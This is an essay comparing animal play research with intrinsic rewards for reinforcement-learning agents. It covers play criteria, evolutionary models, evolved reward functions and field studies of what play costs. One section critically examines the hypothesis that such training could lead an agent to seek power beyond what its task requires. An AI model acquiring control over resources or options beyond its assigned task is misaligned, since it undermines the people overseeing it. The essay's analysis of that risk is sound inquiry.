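# What animal play research suggests about intrinsic drives in open-ended learning agents

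## Play, intrinsic drives and the question about artificial agents

Play is behaviour, such as chasing, wrestling, leaping and handling objects, that young animals of many species repeat with no obvious immediate use. It takes time and energy, and it can be dangerous. South American fur seal pups play in tidal pools within reach of the sea lions that hunt them. In 1991 the biologist Robert Harcourt reported 102 sea lion attacks on young fur seals. Twenty-six ended in a kill, and in 85% of those the pup had been playing. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi cite his count in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea* as a measure of how dangerous play can be. But if pups spend about 85% of their time in the pools playing, we would expect a similar figure even if play itself added no danger.

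Still, the pups get no food from these games, and biologists have argued for more than a century about why natural selection would preserve the habit. Computer scientists have lately become interested in play too, and some train artificial agents with rewards for meeting something new, improving their predictions or gaining control over their surroundings. One hope behind such work, mentioned in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on play, is that machines that play may behave more robustly and flexibly. A less comfortable possibility is that an agent trained this way would come to value its own capability as an end in itself, and that this would amount to seeking power.

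### What counts as play

Observers used to recognise play mostly by its resemblance to their own. Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, remark that people apply the word more readily the more an animal is like a human. A dog with a slipper seems an easy case, a turtle with a ball much less so. To reduce the guesswork the ethologist Gordon Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, restated five criteria from his earlier book on the subject. A behaviour has to meet all five, each in at least one respect, before he counts it as play:

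1. It is not fully functional where it occurs: some part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival.
2. It is voluntary, or spontaneous, or pleasurable, or rewarding, or "autotelic", meaning done for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. The animal may leave out the final bite, exaggerate a movement, or perform it clumsily or early in life.
4. The animal repeats it during at least part of its development, in a similar but not rigidly fixed form.
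5. It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and free of serious stress, with no pressing need to forage, mate or escape. Mild stress such as boredom may encourage it.

Llamazares-Martín and Palagi apply the list to a sea lion pup that climbs on its mother and bites her face. The pup gains no immediate benefit from this and starts it unprompted. It does this only early in life, often repeats it many times in one bout, and is at an age when its mother's milk meets its needs.

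The second criterion is loose because its alternatives are joined by "or", so a behavior has to meet only one of them. A researcher can classify a turtle's pushing of a basketball as play because the turtle began it spontaneously, without showing that the turtle enjoys anything. Burghardt intended this, and he left pleasure out of his one-sentence summary of the criteria because it is hard to establish in turtles and fish. Finding that a species plays therefore does not establish whether its members want to play for its own sake.

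Some cases remain doubtful even with the list. In *Chimpanzee locomotor risk-taking points to the importance of parental and alloparental supervision*, Murray, MacLatchy and Sarringhaus (2026) recorded how often wild chimpanzees in Uganda leaped or dropped through the trees without holding a branch. According to Mongabay's *Risk-taking comes earlier in chimpanzees than in humans, study finds* (2026), the sample was 119 animals aged from about 2 to 65, and infants up to five years old did this most. Much of this looks like play, but the study measured risk-taking, not play, and a leap across a gap can also be an ordinary way to reach the next tree.

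Researchers usually sort play into three types. For *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, Kunz, Falkner and colleagues (2024) followed young wild orangutans on Sumatra and Borneo from the morning nest to the evening nest and noted their activity every two minutes. They counted twirling upside down as locomotor play, ripping off leaves and throwing them away as object play, and wrestling or chasing without aggression as social play. About 11% of the solitary bouts combined object and locomotor play. Biologists still dispute whether the three types evolved separately and serve different functions, so general claims about play need care. Laboratory work on play has concentrated on wrestling in rats, and those results may not hold for an orangutan playing alone with a stick.

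Object play is also hard to separate from exploration. In an example from Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, an animal that has never seen a melon may inspect it, break it open and eat it. This is exploration, because it yields information about the melon. The animal may also roll the melon and try to balance on it long after it has stopped being new, which is play. Kunz and colleagues, however, counted exploratory handling as object play. The distinction matters for the comparison with machines because a training signal for novelty corresponds to inspecting the melon and has little to do with balancing on it.

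### Two kinds of explanation

We can explain why seal pups wrestle by giving the reason natural selection favoured the behaviour (an ultimate explanation) or by describing what moves an individual pup to wrestle now (a proximate explanation).

An animal's motive for playing can be quite different from the reason that motive evolved. Suppose that pups vary in how much they enjoy wrestling, and that the variation is partly inherited. Pups that enjoy it more will wrestle more. If wrestling makes them better fighters, and better fighters leave more offspring, then the enjoyment spreads through the population. The gain in skill explains why the enjoyment exists, but no pup in this example wants to become a better fighter or has any idea that wrestling will make it one. *Human Consciousness* draws a similar distinction between the immediate and remote gains of an activity, and places the apparent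 contradiction between them at the centre of the scholarly debate about play.

Evidence for one kind of explanation is therefore weak evidence for the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes play as clearly rewarding, but says its function "remains in dispute". An early clue to the proximate explanation came from rhesus monkeys that explored puzzle boxes although nobody rewarded them. This was a problem for the psychology of the time, which explained behaviour by outside rewards and punishments, so in 1950 Harry Harlow and colleagues proposed a separate drive, comparable to hunger or thirst.

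Ultimate (evolutionary) explanations of play often start from its drawbacks. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* argues that because play is widespread and has persisted, its benefit to the player must outweigh the time and resources it takes and the exposure to predators. Kunz and colleagues likewise expect play to be adaptive, given how common and how demanding it is. Possible benefits include stronger muscles, practice for adult tasks, social bonds and readiness for surprises.

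Burghardt is more cautious, and he seems right to be. He warns that play has no single origin, cannot have a single function, and perhaps in some cases has none. Some play may grow out of boredom, immature behaviour or spare metabolic energy and do no lasting good or harm. Other play may keep an animal in condition, and some may be essential to its development, but researchers do not yet know which play falls into which category. The argument that play must have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks cannot settle this, because selection acts on whole animals. Dolphins blow nets of bubbles to trap fish, and the encyclopedia entry suggests they may also blow bubbles when no fish are around, simply out of habit. A wasteful by-product like this can persist as long as the benefit of the useful behaviour outweighs the waste. *Animal play and evolution* (Burghardt, Pellis and colleagues, 2024) still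 calls play "enigmatic".

### How artificial agents learn

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) sets out its vocabulary, which can be explained with one of the survey's examples, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the game, a character moves between rooms and collects keys, torches and other objects.

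The state is the current situation: which room the character is in, where it stands, what it carries. An action is one of the moves available, such as a step or a jump. After each action the game passes to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is simply a number. In this game the number stays at zero until the character finds an object or reaches an exit. The policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

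r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward after the first action, r₁ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives less weight to distant rewards.

An agent that begins with random moves will almost never complete the long sequence that leads to the first key, and until it does, it gets no reward to learn from. Programmers can add smaller rewards by hand along the way, but Aubret and colleagues note that this takes expert knowledge and often goes wrong in unexpected ways. Rewards for novelty became attractive largely because they give the agent some signal before it has found any key.

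The reward is a quantity in the training procedure. It changes the policy, but the policy need not observe it, and developers can remove it after training and still run the policy.

An open-ended learning agent keeps acquiring skills as it meets new tasks or sets them for itself, with no fixed final task, unlike an agent trained only to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. One technique that makes this practical is a policy that takes a goal as an input alongside the state. In a maze, for instance, a single policy can learn to reach any position it is given as a goal. If the agent also chooses which goal to try next, and the environment is rich enough, it need never run out of goals to train on. In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues call such agents "autotelic", a word that also appears in Burghardt's second criterion.

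### Two senses of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" is used differently for people and for machines. Aubret and colleagues illustrate intrinsic motivation with a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting, in contrast to one who does it for the grade. They then apply the idea to machines as a kind of reward. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of the environment, whatever the agent has experienced before, while an intrinsic reward depends on that experience. For example, an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, is high on the first visit to a room and shrinks on later ones. A programmer writes the formula for the intrinsic reward and typically adds the result, multiplied by a weight, to the reward for the task.

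An agent intrinsically values something when it wants that thing for its own sake. Saying that a machine does this is a claim about the trained agent, and nobody can verify it by reading the few lines of code that define the reward bonus.

Suppose that an agent trained with a novelty bonus opens every door it comes to. It may just have learned a routine of opening doors. It may open them because keys often lie behind them, in which case new rooms have only instrumental value for it, as a means to a further goal. Or it may value seeing new rooms. All three agents could behave identically in training, but they would behave differently in a building where keys never lie behind doors and opening a door uses up a key. The agent with a routine would still open doors, including doors to rooms it knows well. The agent seeking keys would stop once it had learned how the building works. The agent that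 values new rooms would give up keys to see them and, if someone locked the doors, would look for another way in.

Animals are an imperfect model for artificial agents. Evolution built pleasure into the animal, where it operates for life, whereas an exploration bonus is usually part of the training software and may be gone when the agent is used. The bonus resembles natural selection because it shapes the learner from outside, but it also resembles pleasure because it responds from moment to moment to what the learner does. How much animal research applies to artificial agents depends heavily on which resemblance is closer, and that may differ between a policy frozen after training and one that keeps learning from its bonus in use.

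### The argument in four steps

The worry about artificial agents can be written as a chain:

1. Competence is useful.
2. Selection, or training, therefore rewards the activities that build competence.
3. The learner comes to want those activities, or the competence itself, for their own sake.
4. That want leads the learner to seek power, which here means acquiring or keeping control over resources, options or other agents beyond what its assigned task needs.

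Few people would dispute step 1 in general terms. To test it, researchers can measure whether animals that are better at climbing, fighting or fleeing live longer and have more offspring, and whether agents with a wider range of skills learn new tasks faster.

The "therefore" in step 2 needs more support than it seems to, because animals can also build skill without playing. *The practicality of practice* presents a mathematical model in which a grazing animal gets better at evading predators both when it plays and when it simply feeds, so play must bring enough extra benefit to make up for the lost feeding time. Models of this kind show when selection could favour play. Testing whether play actually builds adult skill requires long-term field studies and play-deprivation experiments, in which young animals are reared with no play or much less than normal. The encyclopedia entry describes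 the evidence for a direct link as limited. For machines, the step is often true by construction, since a designer who believes that exploration builds competence writes a reward for it. The argument about machines could therefore hold even if play turned out to do little for animals.

Step 3 requires evidence about the learner's own motives, which can come from experiments on what animals will work for and what happens in their brains when they play, or from tests of artificial agents like the one with the doors. The "or" in the step's wording also joins two different desires. A pup that loves wrestling needs only an opponent and a patch of beach to satisfy it. The desire to be capable is much more general, and ordinary observations of play don't require us to assume that an animal has it.

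That general desire is what makes step 4 plausible. Aubret and colleagues describe empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has from a given state. Like the measure's inventors, they suggest that a drive for such control could explain why animals try to dominate their packs and why people want status and money. This is a conjecture, and they report no experiment to support it. Animal play, if anything, suggests the opposite. Kunz and colleagues note that play is among the first activities to stop when an animal comes under stress, so the drive behind it gives way easily to other needs. The direct evidence on step 4 consists of mathematical results about which goals make control worth having, and trials in which an agent can take more control than its task requires. These trials need careful interpretation, because an agent can also seek power purely as a means to some ordinary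 goal, without step 3 having happened.

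## Mathematical models of why play and its rewards evolve

Biologists disagree about what play does for an animal, so we can't assume that natural selection favours play because it builds competence. Perhaps the most common hypothesis is that play is practice. In the 1890s the German philosopher Karl Groos described it as "instinctive activity exerted for purposes of practice or exercise, and without serious intent". If he was right, a kitten that pounces on leaves should become a better hunter than one that doesn't, and a species' play should resemble the serious behaviour it prepares for.

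Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001), in *Mammalian play*, proposed instead that play trains young animals to cope, physically and emotionally, when something unexpectedly goes wrong. This would help explain why play is much more varied and exaggerated than an efficient drill. They derived 24 predictions from the idea and compared them with those of four rival hypotheses.

According to Burghardt's surplus resource theory, an animal plays when it has more time and energy than it can put to serious use, as a young mammal often does while its mother supplies milk. Pellis, Pellis and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Is play a behavior system, and, if so, what kind?* that play-like behaviour first emerges as a by-product, when some functional behaviour, such as foraging, develops incompletely. In some lineages, evolution later reorganises these incomplete behaviours into a specific system for play.

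These hypotheses are more compatible than they look, because some concern how play began and others concern what it does now. Play could have started as a leftover of immature foraging and become useful practice much later. A model that explains why animals still play may therefore not explain why play first evolved.

### Choosing between food, play and rest

An animal that needs to get better at foraging could just forage, which is better practice than play and also brings in food. In *The practicality of practice*, Mallpress and Špinka use a model to test whether play could still be worthwhile.

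Their model covers 200 time steps, from the age at which a young mammal can move about on its own to sexual maturity. At each step the animal uses its spare time to forage, play or rest. The model tracks the animal's energy reserves, x, from 0 to 300, and its ability, a, from 0 to 100. In each of the first 50 steps, the animal also has a 70% chance of getting 3 units of energy from its mother. It starves if its reserves reach zero. It scores 1 if it reaches step 200 with at least 150 units of energy, and 0 otherwise.

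The default values make play look like a poor choice:

| Per step | Forage | Play | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy spent | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Energy found | 5, with probability 0.7 | none | none |
| Chance of gaining a point of ability | 0.8 | 0.5 | none |
| Chance that a predator kills the animal | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

In Mallpress and Špinka's model, play uses more energy than foraging, yields no food and produces less learning. Its only advantage is that it is ten times safer. They justify this assumption by supposing that young animals play in sheltered places while a parent watches, though some species, such as the fur seals Harcourt studied, play in dangerous places.

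To find the best choice in every situation, they worked backwards from the end, a method called dynamic programming. At step 200 the value of each state is known: 1 with enough energy, 0 without. At step 199 the value of an activity is the chance of surviving it multiplied by the average value of the states it may lead to. The best activity is the one with the highest value, and its value becomes the value of the state. In outline,

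U*(x, a, t) = max [(1 − m) × E U*(x′, a′, t + 1)]

where the maximum is over the three activities, m is the risk of predation during the activity, E is an average over chance events, and x′ and a′ are the animal's energy and ability afterwards. Repeating the calculation back to the first step gives a complete table of what the animal should do at every age, energy level and ability.

In the first version of the model, ability protects the animal from predators while it forages. The foraging risk starts at 0.005 per step, higher than in the table, and falls linearly to 0.0002 at full ability. The best policy is to spend all spare time playing until the milk stops. Play then drops steeply and ends around step 150.

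A rough calculation from these values, using averages and ignoring starvation, shows how that can happen. Suppose the animal starts with 100 units of energy. If it never plays, it needs to forage for about 58 steps to finish with 150 units and can rest for the other 142 steps, with about a 21% total chance of being eaten. If it plays for the first 50 steps instead, it burns 100 more units than it would by resting and needs another 40 steps of foraging to recover them, but its total risk falls to about 19%. The risk falls because play replaces the most dangerous foraging, when the animal is a complete novice, with extra foraging near the end, when it is skilled and foraging is almost as safe as play.

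The advantage is small, and it depends on foraging being very dangerous for novices. Mallpress and Špinka varied one value at a time and checked whether play still made up at least 5% of the animal's choices. In this version, it did only if a novice's risk while foraging was at least 0.0012 per step, six times the risk of playing.

### Why play is a poor way to learn to hunt

The second version is meant for predators such as wildcats. Ability now raises the chance of finding food, from 10% for a novice to 90% for an expert, and foraging carries a constant risk of 0.002. Play is optimal only early in life, and essentially never after weaning, even though one might expect it to do best here because stalking and pouncing look so much like hunting.

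The default values again suggest why. A novice hunter gains on average 0.5 units of energy per step and spends 2, so it loses 1.5. That comes to a loss of about 1.9 units for each point of ability learned by hunting, compared with 6 for each point learned by playing. Play is still safer, but that safety matters less than in the first version because better hunters are no less exposed to predators than novices. Milk can supply the energy needed to learn by playing for a while, but once it stops, the animal has to learn by hunting.

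This result holds only in narrow ranges. Play falls below 5% of choices if it uses more than 3 units of energy, if its chance of improving ability is less than 0.5, or if novices succeed in more than 10% of their hunts. It also falls below 5% if the milk lasts for fewer than 10 steps or more than 50. Most of these limits equal the default values, so a slight change in the wrong direction is enough to push play below 5%.

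Part of this fragility comes from the 5% threshold, however. With the default values, about 40% of the animals play at any one time during the first 30 steps, and none play after weaning. Play therefore makes up between 6% and 10% of all choices, so this version barely exceeds the threshold. A small drop in play takes it below 5%, even if some play remains optimal.

In the third version, ability raises the chance of breeding at maturity from 10% to 90%. If animals learn nothing relevant from foraging, as might be true of rats, which feed alone, play is worthwhile even when it uses 14 units of reserves per step or has only a 1% chance of improving ability. Mallpress and Špinka find this result less compelling, since animals will of course play if nothing else can train them. They also modelled animals that hunt in groups, such as wolves, and learn social skills better from foraging than from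 play. These animals forage first, begin to play around step 25 and stop around step 150. Observers have seen play rise and fall similarly in several species. But play becomes very rare in this variant if reserves above the 150-unit threshold add to the animal's eventual success, as they probably do in many species.

The model shows that play can be worthwhile practice even if the real activity teaches more. It doesn't show that play is practice, because Mallpress and Špinka assumed that play has a chance of raising ability. They acknowledge this, and also that nothing in the equations identifies the activity as play. The activity could equally be a deliberate drill or a walk to learn the landscape.

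Mallpress and Špinka can only speculate about why animals play instead of repeating the same movements. Real prey and opponents are unpredictable, so varied movements may prepare an animal better than repeated ones, as the training-for-the-unexpected hypothesis proposes. Play may also improve several abilities at once, or help animals discover new ways of doing things.

Schank, Burghardt and Pellis (2018), in *Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play*, also assume that animals learn something from play, but the benefit of what they learn is less obvious in this model. Juveniles that play fairly often enough become adults that pool their food and divide it equally. The others keep whatever they find. Sharing makes an adult's income steadier without raising its average. If each adult has an 8.75% chance per step of finding 40 units, sharers and non-sharers both average 3.5 units per step,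 but a lone forager gets either nothing or 40, with a variance of 0.0875 × 0.9125 × 40² = 127.75, and sharing reduces that variance. A steady income is better for parents in the model because they must wait between births and can't turn a windfall into offspring straight away. Fair play evolved even though each bout could kill the player, and it was especially likely to evolve when food came in large amounts that were hard to get.

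### Can play spread without any benefit?

Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt (2015), in *To play or not to play?*, modeled play that teaches no skills. They simulated a population whose food supply was fixed for each generation. The animals foraged when their energy fell below a threshold and otherwise rested. A mutant gene made some of them play during part of their resting time. Play burned energy and made death more likely than rest did.

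The gene still spread to the whole population when food was plentiful at the start, and the animals ended up playing about 10% of the time when they weren't hungry. Players got hungry sooner, so they went back to foraging sooner and ate more of the shared food before the others started. Auerbach and colleagues compare this to spite, since players harm themselves but may harm their competitors more.

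When play improved foraging in the model, it spread faster but didn't last. Players spent more and more time playing and used up the food too quickly, until their population collapsed and play disappeared. So play may not persist even if it benefits each player.

I would not read much about real animals into the details of this model, partly because every animal in it has the same hunger threshold. A mutant that foraged a little earlier without playing would presumably get the same head start while using less energy. But the simulation does show that a wasteful activity can become universal without making any animal more competent, so the fact that a species plays is, by itself, weak evidence for the practice hypothesis.

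*The evolution of two types of play* (Smaldino, Palagi and colleagues, 2019) addresses why many species hardly play at all. In its model, simple play emerges only if its early benefits make up for what the animal could have gained by using the time and energy differently. Whether complex play then evolves depends on the species' life history, including how the benefits and drawbacks of play are spread over time. Mallpress and Špinka summarise the outcome as lineages evolving simple play, complex play or none, depending on how much extra energy play takes.

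This seems to conflict with Auerbach and colleagues' result, since the players in their model get no direct benefit. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a benefit. Their players do gain food that others would have eaten, but only because everyone draws on one limited supply. Energy is central to both models, which fits the surplus resource theory. We can't tell from either model whether play in any particular species began as practice or as waste.

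### Evolving the reward itself

In all of these models, the animal's behaviour comes from its genes or from a table of best choices, so the animal doesn't have to want anything. Real animals learn much of what they do, and natural selection can influence what they learn by changing what they find rewarding. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) studied this directly by searching for the rewards that would make an artificial learner most successful.

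They kept two quantities apart. Fitness, F, is the score for a whole lifetime, and the learner never sees it. The reward function, r, sets the rewards that the learner does receive. The best reward function is the one that produces the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the learner's whole life history when it learns from r, and the average is over many environments and lives. One candidate for r rewards exactly what fitness measures. The search includes that candidate, so the winner can't do worse than it. The question is whether another candidate can do better.

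In the first experiment, the learner lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Two of the four corners each held a box, and the boxes' positions changed only between lives. A closed box always contained food. When the learner opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the learner had to eat in the next step or the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance per step of closing again. Only eating increased fitness, by one per meal.

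Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. Each gave a value to every combination of the learner's hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other the learner lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, a crude version of a childhood in which nothing it does can yet raise its fitness. These were the winners:

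| Situation | Reward, food throughout | Reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, neither box half-open | −0.01 to −0.05 | −0.05 |

Both winning reward functions give the highest reward for eating, but they also favour opening a box. When food is available throughout life, a hungry learner gets a positive reward for opening one. When food arrives only halfway through life, that reward is slightly negative, but less negative than the reward for any other hungry state, and the learner is hungry nearly all the time. It therefore spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which Singh and colleagues describe as play. When the food arrives, it already knows the way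 to both boxes and how to open them.

Learners with the best of the winning rewards ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Those with the best food-only reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. But the reward for opening boxes had to be moderate. Under some reward functions, learners kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

A second experiment produced a more general reward. A simulated bird searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. It could not see the worm until it stood on the same square, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at random in one of the other two. Its reward was a weighted sum of a term for having eaten and a term for taking an action it had not recently taken in its current position. The second term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action there.

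When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best combination of rewards weighted eating at 0.147 and neglected actions at 0.989, and with it the bird ate about 409 worms.

### Why rewarding a means can beat rewarding the end

In the second experiment, the bird ate more when it cared less about eating because it planned with a faulty model of its world. It treated what it could currently see as all it needed to know, so it learned to expect worms in places where it had found them before. With food as its only reward, it got stuck acting on that mistaken expectation. The reward for neglected actions kept it moving through the corridors, although its beliefs about worms stayed wrong.

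The boxes illustrate a different limitation. Food arrives only after a long sequence of correct moves, and the learner may not live long enough to work that sequence out. A reward for opening boxes gives it useful feedback earlier. This reward, found by searching across many lives, in effect stores the information that boxes lead to food, and each learner finds out where the boxes are during its own life.

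Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for the learner's limitations. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if its only aim were to have as many descendants as possible. If so, the advantage of rewarding the means to that end should shrink as learners get better at working out what leads to what.

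On this account there is also no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Eating, like play, is only a means to leaving offspring, though a more direct one. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) accepts that evolved rewards like the one for boxes can lie on a continuum with rewards for food, but argues that, unlike rewards for curiosity, they lack a mechanism that measures what the learner knows.

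These were exhaustive or guided computer searches, and the researchers chose what counted as fitness. Later work has come closer to natural selection. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated animals inherit the weights of their reward function, learn from it during their lives, and die if they run out of energy. The weights evolve through births and deaths, with no separate score to rank them. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step, is a different process, so these results don't necessarily carry over to trained agents.

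### From particular rewards to a general drive

Singh and colleagues' experiments support the claim that selection can make an activity rewarding because it builds competence, but they give much less support to the idea that selection would make competence itself rewarding. The learner in the first experiment became good at finding its way around, but it was rewarded for half-open boxes. In a world without boxes, it would never receive that part of its reward.

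A general reward for capability also could not have been selected, because none was among the candidates. The 54,000 functions depended only on hunger and the state of the boxes. The bird's reward for neglected actions is more general, since it would apply in any world with places and actions, but Singh and colleagues included it because they expected exploration to help. And because it rewards variety, the bird would receive it even if it learned nothing from exploring the corridors.

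Evolution could still plausibly favour a broader reward sometimes. In Singh and colleagues' framework, a good reward function captures what stays the same across environments. If every environment has boxes of food, a reward for opening boxes is enough. But if the useful objects differ from one life to the next, a reward tied to any one of them will often be worthless, and a reward for something more abstract could do better.

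Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) argue in *Empowerment* that selection gives too little feedback to fit an animal's behaviour to every situation it might meet. Selection may instead have given animals a general stand-in for fitness, such as a preference for states in which they have more control over their surroundings. They point out that people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. In the weaker form of the conjecture, which they propose for animals, the animal only has to behave as if it were maximising control and need not calculate it. They say their work does not yet settle whether this is true.

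Broad rewards have also proved difficult to make work in practice. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, reports that each existing general-purpose reward fails in characteristic ways, and suggests that some could be combined to offset one another's weaknesses. Animals may have evolved a similar compromise, with several fairly specific rewards for wrestling, chasing and handling objects instead of one reward for being capable.

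## Field studies of what play costs and whether it pays in adulthood

Mathematical models of play depend on assumptions about how much an animal loses by playing and how much it gains later. Field biologists have tried to measure both in wild animals, and so far the losses have been easier to document than the gains.

### Predators and disease

Harcourt's fur seals are striking evidence that play can kill, since about 22 of the 26 dead pups had been playing. How much danger play adds depends on p, the share of their time within reach of sea lions that pups spend playing. A minute of play is then more dangerous than a minute of anything else by a factor of

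(22 / 4) ÷ (p / (1 − p))

Play is 22 times as dangerous as the pups' other activities if they play for a fifth of that time, and 5.5 times as dangerous if they play for half of it. The sample is also small, so if Harcourt had misjudged what just two of the pups were doing, the 5.5 would become 3.3 or 12, depending on the direction of the error.

The danger of play also depends on whether we count only the time pups spend playing or all the time they spend at the pools. Play could be dangerous because an animal absorbed in a playmate is less attentive to its surroundings, as Llamazares-Martín and Palagi point out. But if pups go to the pools mainly to play, then play exposes them to sea lions even if a playing pup is no easier to catch than a resting one.

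Play can also spread disease. In *The Price of Play*, Kuehl, Elzner and colleagues (2008) analysed births, deaths and behaviour in two chimpanzee communities in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, using records from 1984 to 2006 for one and from 1995 to 2006 for the other. Young chimpanzees there play most at about two and a half years old, when they average almost seven playmates, compared with fewer than three in their first year. Infants also pretend to bite each other and put objects in their mouths, which gives a respiratory virus many chances to spread.

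Infant chimpanzee deaths at Taï peak just after birth, at around two and a half years, and at five or six. Newborns are fragile, and at five or six the young are weaned and lose the antibodies in their mothers' milk. Kuehl and colleagues found no comparable event at two and a half, except that play peaks at that age.

The deaths also followed a regular rhythm, which they explain like this:

1. An outbreak kills several infants at about the same time.
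2. The mothers soon conceive again, so a large group of infants arrives together about a year later.
3. A little over two years after that, this large group reaches the age of most play, and another outbreak becomes likely.

Infant mortality in one period accounted for about 30% of the variation in mortality 28 months later. This lag matches the time between the age at which newborns die and the age at which play and deaths peak. The number of infants rose and fell in a longer cycle of a little more than three years.

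Weather is an unlikely cause, because deaths in the two neighbouring communities rose and fell at different times. Seasonal differences also fit the disease explanation. In the months with the most fruit, infants played more than twice as much and with more than twice as many partners, and deaths were more likely to come several at a time than when fruit was scarce.

However, none of this compares playful infants with less playful ones. Kuehl and colleagues estimated a community's playfulness by multiplying the number of infants of each age by the average amount of play at that age. Their index predicted mortality better than the number of infants alone (R² of 0.75 against 0.41), but they had averaged the months into 12 groups, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. The index also measures the mix of ages, so anything else that made infants of two or three likely to catch or spread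 a virus would produce the same result.

Some of the danger behind these deaths may be too recent to have influenced the evolution of play. Kuehl and colleagues had shown earlier that two human respiratory viruses caused repeated outbreaks at Taï, and infants' risk of dying rose about fivefold after the chimpanzees became used to researchers. Nobody had identified the pathogens for the earlier years, and Kuehl and colleagues caution that their samples are too small for very strong conclusions.

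Another reason these deaths may be weak evidence of selection against play is that infants of all ages died in the outbreaks, not just those at the most playful age. If an infant that didn't play was still likely to catch the virus from one that did, avoiding play gave it little advantage. Natural selection would then do little to reduce play, however many infants died.

### Energy and growth

For a long time biologists thought play used little energy. Lee (2015), in *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, cites a study of kittens in which play made up at most 9% of their daily energy use. A study of pronghorn, a North American antelope, estimated that a fawn would weigh 7% more at 12 weeks if it put its play energy into growth instead. These figures are compatible, since a small daily use of energy can add up to a noticeable difference in size. But the pronghorn figure was calculated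 rather than measured by comparing fawns that played with fawns that never did.

Wild Assamese macaques in Thailand provide more direct evidence. Andreas Berghänel and colleagues measured young macaques from photographs, from birth to the age of six, and recorded when each one mastered various movements. Those that played more mastered the movements sooner but grew more slowly. Lee puts the difference in growth at about 30% and calls it substantial. Males played more and grew more slowly than females.

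The macaques also kept playing in seasons when food was short, which is surprising if play is a luxury. Lee contrasts them with dairy calves, which stop playing while farmers wean them. Young macaques may need some skills so urgently that they are better off small and agile than large and clumsy. Or macaques may have a stronger drive to play than calves do, whatever the consequences.

Mothers may bear some of the burden as well. *Maternal ranging strategies facilitate offspring social play at energetic cost* covers more than 2,200 days of observing 14 orangutan mothers, which spend much of their time alone with their young. On days when their offspring played with another infant, mothers travelled farther and fed less. They also did this to some extent on days when they met another orangutan but the infants didn't play. Some of the burden therefore comes from competing for food with other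 orangutans, whose company an infant needs for social play.

Correlations between food and play are hard to interpret because an animal that finds food easily may differ in other ways from one that doesn't. Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues had already found that meerkat pups that gained more weight over six weeks played more. To avoid the problem with correlations, they ran an experiment, reported in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* (2002). They gave extra food to wild pups, adolescents and adults for 48 weeks, and these animals played more than twice as much as meerkats that got no extra food.

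The weight a meerkat gained in a day did not predict how much it played afterwards, so play depended on how well nourished it was over weeks. Sharpe and colleagues also checked whether the fed animals played more only because they needed less time to find food. They concluded that the extra energy itself contributed, which fits Burghardt's surplus resource theory.

The experiment shows convincingly that a shortage of energy limits play, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary meerkat loses by playing. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test whether meerkats that play more on the same amount of food end up smaller, die sooner or have fewer young.

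Sharpe and colleagues nevertheless concluded that play must be adaptive, because it used energy and could reduce a juvenile's later breeding success. That conclusion needs separate evidence of a benefit. Surplus resource theory would also predict that well-fed meerkats play more, even if play did nothing for them, and Auerbach and colleagues' simulation showed that a wasteful kind of play can spread through a population.

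### How to read a link between play and later success

Most field studies look for a benefit by recording how much each young animal plays and then comparing the more playful animals with the less playful ones, because researchers have no good way to stop some animals from playing and see how they turn out. Lynda Sharpe, who led the feeding experiment, explained in Natural History that she couldn't prevent wild meerkats from playing. Even in captivity, she wrote, researchers had not managed it without disrupting the animals' lives so much that the results were meaningless.

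This creates two difficulties. One is that healthy, well-fed young may play more and also do better later, without play causing their success. For example, piglets establish a ranking at their mother's teats before they start to play, according to *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*. A piglet with a good teat may get more milk, and so may have more energy for play and also be better at sizing up an opponent.

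A simple formula gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose that play has no effect on later success, and that an animal's physical condition is the only thing connecting the two. If the relationships are linear, then

r(play, success) = r(condition, play) × r(condition, success)

where r is a correlation, from −1 to 1. If condition has a correlation of 0.5 with play and 0.6 with success, then play and success will have a correlation of 0.3, although play does nothing. In meerkats, the feeding experiment shows that the link between condition and play is real.

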